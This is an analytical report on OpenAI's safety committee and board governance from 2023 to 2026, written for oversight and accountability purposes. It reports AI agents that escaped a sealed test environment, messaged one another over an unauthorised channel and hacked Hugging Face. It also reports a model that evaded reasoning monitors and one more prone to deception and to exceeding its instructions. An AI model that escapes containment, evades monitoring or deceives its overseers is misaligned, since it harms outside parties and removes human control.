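For employees, the best evidence is mildly discouraging. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by RAND Europe, covers 80 studies of how senior leaders affect safety at work. Most found only correlations. The only randomised trial tested a training programme for senior leaders and owners of small businesses. Their companies' formal safety policies improved, but a year later employees did not report better leadership or a better safety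 climate. The trial's researchers thought a year might have been too short. Small businesses are also very different from AI developers, but the result fits what outside experts found at Boeing, where good written procedures had not convinced employees that they could speak up safely.

There is even less research on boards. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) found a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanics of how boards affect health and safety at work. Injury rates measure how safe employees are, not whether they trust the directors.

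The public is harder to study than either group, because most people have never heard of a company's board committees and no market price reflects their opinion. An AI company could at least survey its own staff anonymously, before it creates a committee and every year afterwards, to ask whether they expect a safety warning to reach the directors and whether they would feel safe giving one. If an outside body ran the survey and published the results, people outside the company could also see whether the committee had changed anything.

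## OpenAI: from the 2023 board crisis to a committee with power to stop a release

OpenAI's employees made clear in November 2023 that they did not trust its directors. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, employees and investors forced it to reinstate him within four days. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and the committee oversees a company that Altman still runs.

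### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, few boards have had more control over a company than OpenAI's had in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, so no founder or investor could vote the directors out the way Mark Zuckerberg could at Facebook. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. On November 17 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

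Much of what the public knows about their reasons comes from a trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was suing the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable purpose. The witnesses testified under oath, but two of them had voted to dismiss Altman, so they were also defending their own decision.

Helen Toner, one of those two directors, testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. By her account, the move to dismiss Altman began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, told her he had serious concerns about him. The board then acted on a pattern of behaviour that included problems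 with honesty, rather than a single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

Tasha McCauley, the other director, had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure if its leaders kept the board informed. She testified that by late 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she also testified that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper implicitly critical of OpenAI's safety policy. The same report says the deployment of GPT-4 in India had been another warning sign for the board.

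Some of the disputed statements concerned reviews by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which assessed risky models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said that if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because a board that lets one model skip review has no way of knowing whether the next one will be harmless.

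### How employees and investors reversed the decision

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

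Murati supported Altman's return because she believed OpenAI was at risk of falling apart, even though she thought he told different people different things, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The directors at Blue Bell had reversed themselves for a similar reason when Paul Kruse threatened to resign. OpenAI's board could legally dismiss anyone, but it could not make the staff stay or the investors keep paying. It had also told employees so little about its reasons that they had little reason to side with it.

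Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. This fits Toner's account and counts against the popular theory that the directors had seen something frightening in a new model. The episode still matters for safety, because a board relies on its chief executive to tell it whether a model has had a safety review, and it can do little about safety if it cannot believe the answer.

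Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the replacement directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who had left.

### The committee with Altman on it

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most severe risks from its models, dates from December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under it, Altman and his team decided whether to release a model, but the new board could reverse their decision, The Edge Singapore reported. No committee yet had the job of working out when the board should do so.

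In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, another leader of OpenAI's safety research, left the company. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune (2024)). On May 28 the board announced its Safety and Security Committee.

Four directors led the committee: the board's chairman, Bret Taylor; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. OpenAI also gave seats to five employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats on a committee meant to check his decisions. The committee made recommendations to the full board but had no power to stop anything itself.

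The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures. Paul Nakasone joined it in June, and Zico Kolter joined while Altman was still a member (OpenAI). In September, OpenAI adopted the review's recommendations in five areas, including stronger security, more outside testing, and a single safety framework that the committee would approve. The committee also recommended "independent governance", which in practice meant that an independent committee would replace it.

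### The committee under Kolter

From September 16, 2024, the committee consisted of Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure from it.

The new committee was clearly more independent of management than the old one, but all four members were also directors of OpenAI, which The Verge pointed out left the extent of their independence unclear. They would share responsibility for the company's finances and strategy with the colleagues whose plans they might have to delay. D'Angelo had at least shown that he could oppose Altman by voting to dismiss him, and he was the only director who had done so and stayed on the board.

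OpenAI has not described the committee's power consistently. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee shared the power to delay a release with the full board. Five months later, in a statement for an international summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having that authority and did not mention the full board. The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, let the committee review decisions and demand reports but gave the board the power to reverse a decision. The difference would matter if three committee members wanted to stop a launch and most of the board did not. A written resolution that the directors signed on September 15, 2024 should settle the question, but OpenAI has never published it.

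### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education, with no say over the release of models.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, under pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025.

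The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. A special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The fullest public version of that list is a six-page memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Seven of its paragraphs directly concern the committee.

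Under paragraph 8, the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and the PBC's charter has to say so. Directors of other PBCs must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. A director who delays a profitable model on safety grounds is therefore doing what the charter requires. But the mission is broad, and a director who thinks faster progress benefits humanity could vote for an early release on that basis. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the version of the mission in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues that this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Paragraph 4 partly addresses his concern by committing the PBC to the principles in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which include long-term safety.

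Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit so that it does not answer to the board of the business it oversees. The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This right must be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, but outsiders cannot check that because the committee's meetings are confidential. OpenAI must send the contract and any important amendment to California's attorney general, but it does not have to publish the contract.

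Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot be a director of the PBC. As chair, Kolter can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety material sent to them. He can therefore hear directors discuss the commercial side of a launch before management brings it to his committee for safety review. The committee's other members can be PBC directors, and in 2025 all three were.

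Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It gives this authority specifically to the committee, not to the full board, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to it. The paragraph mentions releases but not training or the use of a model inside the company. The committee's general task under paragraph 9 includes "model development", so its approval right may also cover training and internal use, but confirming this would require reading the contract.

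Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the paragraph does not guarantee the committee any staff of its own, and any employees the PBC lends it would still depend on the PBC for their careers. Boeing's safety committee at least has an explicit right to hire outside experts.

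Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have another director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager and must have no relationship that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The directors therefore judge one another's independence, whereas the FTC made Facebook leave that decision to a separate nominating committee. The paragraph applies only to the PBC. Apart from the rule about the chair, the memorandum sets no independence test for safety committee members, and it leaves the Foundation's board free to replace them.

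### A model that passes, and a committee that objects

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for this ability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can do far more than that, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A "High" model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. OpenAI's model scores just below "High". The decision would go through these steps:

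1. Employees run automated tests and put the results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms.

2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It could ask for deeper testing by outside experts, but here it accepts the scores and recommends no further action. If its members disagree, its chair decides.

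3. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model. He can accept whatever risk remains, and he can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". He approves the launch.

4. Management briefs the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter and his colleagues learn that the testers had only a few days and did not give the model the tools that a skilled attacker would use. The framework itself treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, so the committee thinks the model may really be above the threshold. It asks for two more weeks of testing, and management refuses.

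5. The committee halts the release. Under the framework alone it would have had to persuade the full board to reverse Altman's decision. Under paragraph 11 it can act by itself, and the fact that the model passed is no defence.

6. Altman can appeal to the PBC's directors, but they may consider only the mission, and the contract with the nonprofit binds the company. If the PBC released the model anyway, the Foundation could enforce the contract or remove the PBC's directors. The attorney general could also take OpenAI to court in San Francisco for breaking the memorandum.

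The remaining way to undo the halt is through the Foundation's board. It could replace members of the committee without giving the attorney general notice, or reduce the committee's authority after giving notice. It might also be able to overrule the committee. The September 2024 resolution and the contract may prevent this, but both are secret. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the PBC.

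The committee's power to halt a model that has passed is useful because the thresholds cover only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that worsened its users' depression would not come near any threshold, yet Kolter has said his committee's work includes effects on mental health (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. If the committee disagreed, it could insist on the original safeguards.

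The framework predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, still refers readers to the older framework for the details of release decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

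### What the critics accept and what they dispute

The most detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at AI safety groups. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the outcome is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. It considers the approval right over safety decisions the most important gain.

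The campaign's main worry is that almost the same people sit on both boards. They must put the mission first when they act for the nonprofit, but consider investors when they act for the PBC, except on safety and security. If they are mostly loyal to the business, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors means very little. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, put the same worry to Stokel-Walker more gently: "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, provided by the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

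Money could also influence the nonprofit itself. The Foundation holds a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this rewards the nonprofit for speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The incentive is weaker than a bonus in that committee members would not receive the shares personally. But the Foundation could do a great deal of charitable work with the money, and a conscientious director might find that harder to ignore than personal gain.

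The objection about secrecy is the hardest to answer. Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can say exactly what "safety and security" covers. It plainly includes a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it may or may not include a deal with the military, a decision to dissolve a safety team, or a choice to train models in a way that makes them harder to monitor. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI still had not explained how it interprets the phrase. It is hard to see how publishing a definition would help an attacker or a competitor, though publishing parts of the contract might.

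The attorneys general could fairly reply that without their intervention, OpenAI might have become a company whose nonprofit had no control over safety. Jennings said that the commitments require "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop the committee on its own. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. Oddly, the memorandum does not require the safety committee to meet the attorney general.

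Part of OpenAI's case is that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, as Kolter told O'Brien. The Foundation says that the attorneys general strengthened its governance, and that it wants directors who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. A practical argument for some overlap between the boards is that a director who attends the PBC's meetings knows about a product long before it is ready for release. Paragraph 10 weakens that argument because it gives Kolter the same information without a seat on the PBC's board.

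Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of the campaign's organisers, said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". He was cautiously optimistic about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

The events of 2023 give some reason to share his caution. The board then had more legal power than the committee has now, and it lost within days because the people it depended on refused to accept its decision. The committee has two advantages over that board. Delaying a model by a few weeks threatens employees and investors much less than dismissing the chief executive did, so they have less reason to revolt. And if the company defied the committee, an attorney general could go to court to enforce its decision, while the directors who dismissed Altman had no agreement that allowed this. Neither advantage helps if the committee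 never learns about a problem.

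## OpenAI's committee in 2026: delays, a serious incident and dismissed staff

In 2026, outsiders got their first real evidence about how the committee works. In May its chair, Zico Kolter, testified under oath about what it had done. Two months later, OpenAI's models hacked another company during a test, and in September OpenAI released a model that it had rated at its highest danger level for cyberattacks.

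### Two formal delays

Kolter testified on May 12 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Six months earlier he had declined to tell a journalist whether the committee had ever held up a release. In court he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He testified that the committee had met no pushback, according to the transcript cited in a review of OpenAI's governance (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

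The formal delays and the requests for data are the best evidence so far that the committee does more than approve what management brings it. The requests are at least as encouraging as the delays, because directors who only wanted to get through the agenda would have little reason to ask for more information.

OpenAI has not disclosed which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it wanted the company to fix. The length matters because a two-day delay would barely affect OpenAI, while a two-month delay could let a competitor release first. Kolter also described requests that management granted, so nobody knows what would happen if management refused one. Executives may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything they objected to. OpenAI could publish the number of delays each year and the length of each without naming a model or helping an attacker.

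### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that OpenAI believed it had sealed off from the internet. They got out and, looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

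Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) is the source for the peak of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart |
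| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the main attack begins |
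| July 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week after the peak of the attack to realise that its own models were behind it, and it had missed chances to stop them for almost two months. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the messages a team had seen in late May, so they repaired the service and let the tests continue. They also could not have told directors about those messages. Boeing's panel of outside experts found a similar disconnect between the factory floor and senior management.

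OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A director who asked about monitoring in June could have received an accurate and reassuring answer, as at BP before the Macondo blowout.

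OpenAI's staff responsible for severe risks were also changing. OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team shortly before the attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company's restructuring. The company's head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving.

### What the committee knew

When it disclosed the attack on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced a review by the company and outside advisers "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It was also regularly briefing the committee on its stricter controls and their effects, including slower research. A week later it promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who assess models before release.

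Everything above concerns what the committee heard after the attack. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the messages in May, the alert in June or the crash in July. OpenAI did not mention the committee in the long account it published on August 26. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported that security practitioners still had questions about the governance structures that would prevent a repeat.

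If the committee did not know, it failed much as Boeing's did before the door plug blew out, by not making sure that bad news would reach it. If it did know, it either accepted the decision to continue testing or could not change it. Employees and regulators would learn more about the committee from finding out whether it knew than from reading its charter.

The attack took place largely over one weekend, too fast for part-time directors to have stopped it, but they could have checked beforehand that somebody had the authority to do so. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can halt a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

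The committee's best-known power, the right to halt releases, was no use in this incident because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also has a separate approval right that may cover models in development, but the contract that would settle this is secret. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests, so a power that applies only at release would fail to cover testing at other companies too.

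### The decision to release Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing work on the model wherever security fell short of new requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it had also stopped part of the training of its forthcoming models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

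OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra went on sale on September 3.

A committee reviewing this decision would have had good evidence on both sides. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model stuck on a very hard task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading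 the monitoring software when researchers told it to. OpenAI had just made that software central to its response to the attack.

The committee could have halted the release by itself, but none of these four announcements about Astra mentions it. OpenAI normally briefs the committee on the tests for major releases, so the committee probably heard the evidence. It may have questioned the executives for days and been satisfied, or listened to a presentation and moved on.

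The committee also had few standards to judge Astra against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards for Critical models, because the company had planned to add them before any model reached that rating. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having added them, and improvised the safeguards as it went along. The directors had to decide whether protections were sufficient while the people who wanted to release the model were still defining what counted as sufficient.

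Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task.

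The cancellation counts in OpenAI's favour because the launch had already been scheduled. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that no private company should make such a decision. A more active committee would not answer that objection, since its members are directors of the same organisation. The committee also cannot get much credit for the cancellation, because it is unclear whether it had any part in it.

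### The September compliance review

Lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, wrote Not For Private Gain's review, grading each commitment OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. They rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt a release, but the only evidence they could cite was Kolter's testimony. They rated it "potentially noncompliant" on three other commitments: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the board of OpenAI's business, the PBC.

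The most practical complaint is about staff. The lawyers found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the business. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced were for grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not reflect his whole view of the committee. A few part-time directors had to review a Critical model and an unprecedented security failure within the same two months. If they had no staff of their own, they depended on the PBC's employees to tell them what to look at.

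The lawyers also counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Nine of the ten sat on the PBC's board as well. The two newest, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

A customer has a weaker conflict of interest than an investor. A bank wants software that works reliably, and Vince might be quicker than most directors to ask what happens when it fails. But a customer also wants early access to the best model, and its chief executive may not want to antagonize the supplier.

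Only one of the six, Adam D'Angelo, has served on the safety committee under Kolter. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. He also owns part of Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. The review lists no commercial ties for Kolter, Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman. The committee therefore looks more independent than the board, which can replace the committee's members.

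The review has clear limits. Its authors had campaigned against the restructuring, and they marked many commitments "presumed compliant" because they could not check them. The committee may also have staff even though none have been announced. OpenAI could settle much of this in the annual public report that the memorandum requires. The first was due around the end of October. The lawyers wanted it to explain when the committee learned of each incident, how it responded, what staff and money it has, and when it has delayed models. They also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show what "safety and security" covers.

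### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI soon dealt with one of the review's complaints. The memorandum required a second director serving only on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that this met the requirement but suspected it was a public relations move, because the announcement came during the uproar over Hugging Face. The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom still sit on both boards.

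Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants good publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these numbers a rough expression of his beliefs, not the output of a model. He reasoned that AI may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while developers still train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

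Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he was encouraged that the other members took the problem seriously. His public statements about the danger would make it embarrassing for him to approve a model casually. At Massey Energy, by contrast, the lead independent director shared the chief executive's low opinion of the safety inspectors. But Christiano has only one vote on the committee and is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

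He also kept his job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from testing the company he oversees or its competitors, but the government loses an experienced evaluator. The recusals do not restrict his work on the committee.

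Christiano wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. He wanted people to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment proves little, and the two delays also prove little until someone outside the company can check them.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October, three safety researchers wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

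*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answers several allegations. The three denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni believed that contact with outside organisations was part of their jobs. They said the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while it was under way, and that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

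This is the researchers' side of the dispute. A company has to protect its secrets, and if they broke clear rules, OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. But their main worry does not depend on who was right. They wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal, so their former colleagues could no longer tell what they were allowed to discuss. An engineer who sees something like the May messages will think about the dismissals before mentioning it to an outside expert, and perhaps even to a manager.

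They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside the company.

They addressed it to the committee because the committee is responsible for overseeing safety, which suggests they thought it might listen. It was also a test the committee could pass fairly easily, by finding out whether the dismissals had made safety staff afraid to speak and telling employees what it had concluded, without discussing anyone's personnel file. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who supports AI whistleblowers, treated the dismissals as evidence that the industry cannot safely regulate itself.

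### Outside assessors arrive

On September 12, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff it calls embedded assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

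Transluce's task is probably the most useful to the committee, because directors who see only test results need to know whether the tests are any good, and executives are poorly placed to tell them. An internal auditor would do the same job, but Transluce will also share its views with the public.

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors because OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

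Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

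That restriction matters most to employees who are afraid of being overheard. Six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI had brought outsiders into the building but had not given these employees a private way to reach them.

The published reports will at least give the committee information that management did not write. Facebook's privacy assessor has a stronger position, because it meets the directors without managers present and the company alone cannot dismiss it. An assessor with similar rights would help OpenAI's committee more than another briefing from executives.

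### Whether anyone trusted OpenAI more

Employees are the people most likely to notice whether a safety committee is working, and there is little sign that OpenAI's committee reassured them. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The three researchers also warned the committee that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In August, OpenAI had reported that meeting its new security standards was very costly and delayed its frontier research, but it did not link this to the committee.

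Employees could worry about the models and still think highly of Kolter. But anyone who believed the committee would block an unsafe release should have had less reason to fear one. If OpenAI kept its strongest models for internal use only, the committee's power to halt releases would matter less, and employees would have to rely on whatever the secret contract lets the committee do about those models.

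California's attorney general, who had negotiated the committee's powers less than a year earlier, began investigating the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded records about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries show that the committee's oversight of OpenAI's review was not enough for regulators, just as the FAA relied on its own inspectors at Boeing. They do not prove that regulators distrust the committee, because regulators would probably have investigated an attack like this however good it was.

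The committee gained a little trust among outside experts. Not For Private Gain's lawyers found it "encouraging" that the committee had used its powers, and they had been among its most persistent critics. They were persuaded by two sentences of testimony that Kolter gave because a competitor had sued OpenAI. The company could have earned that trust earlier by publishing the information itself.

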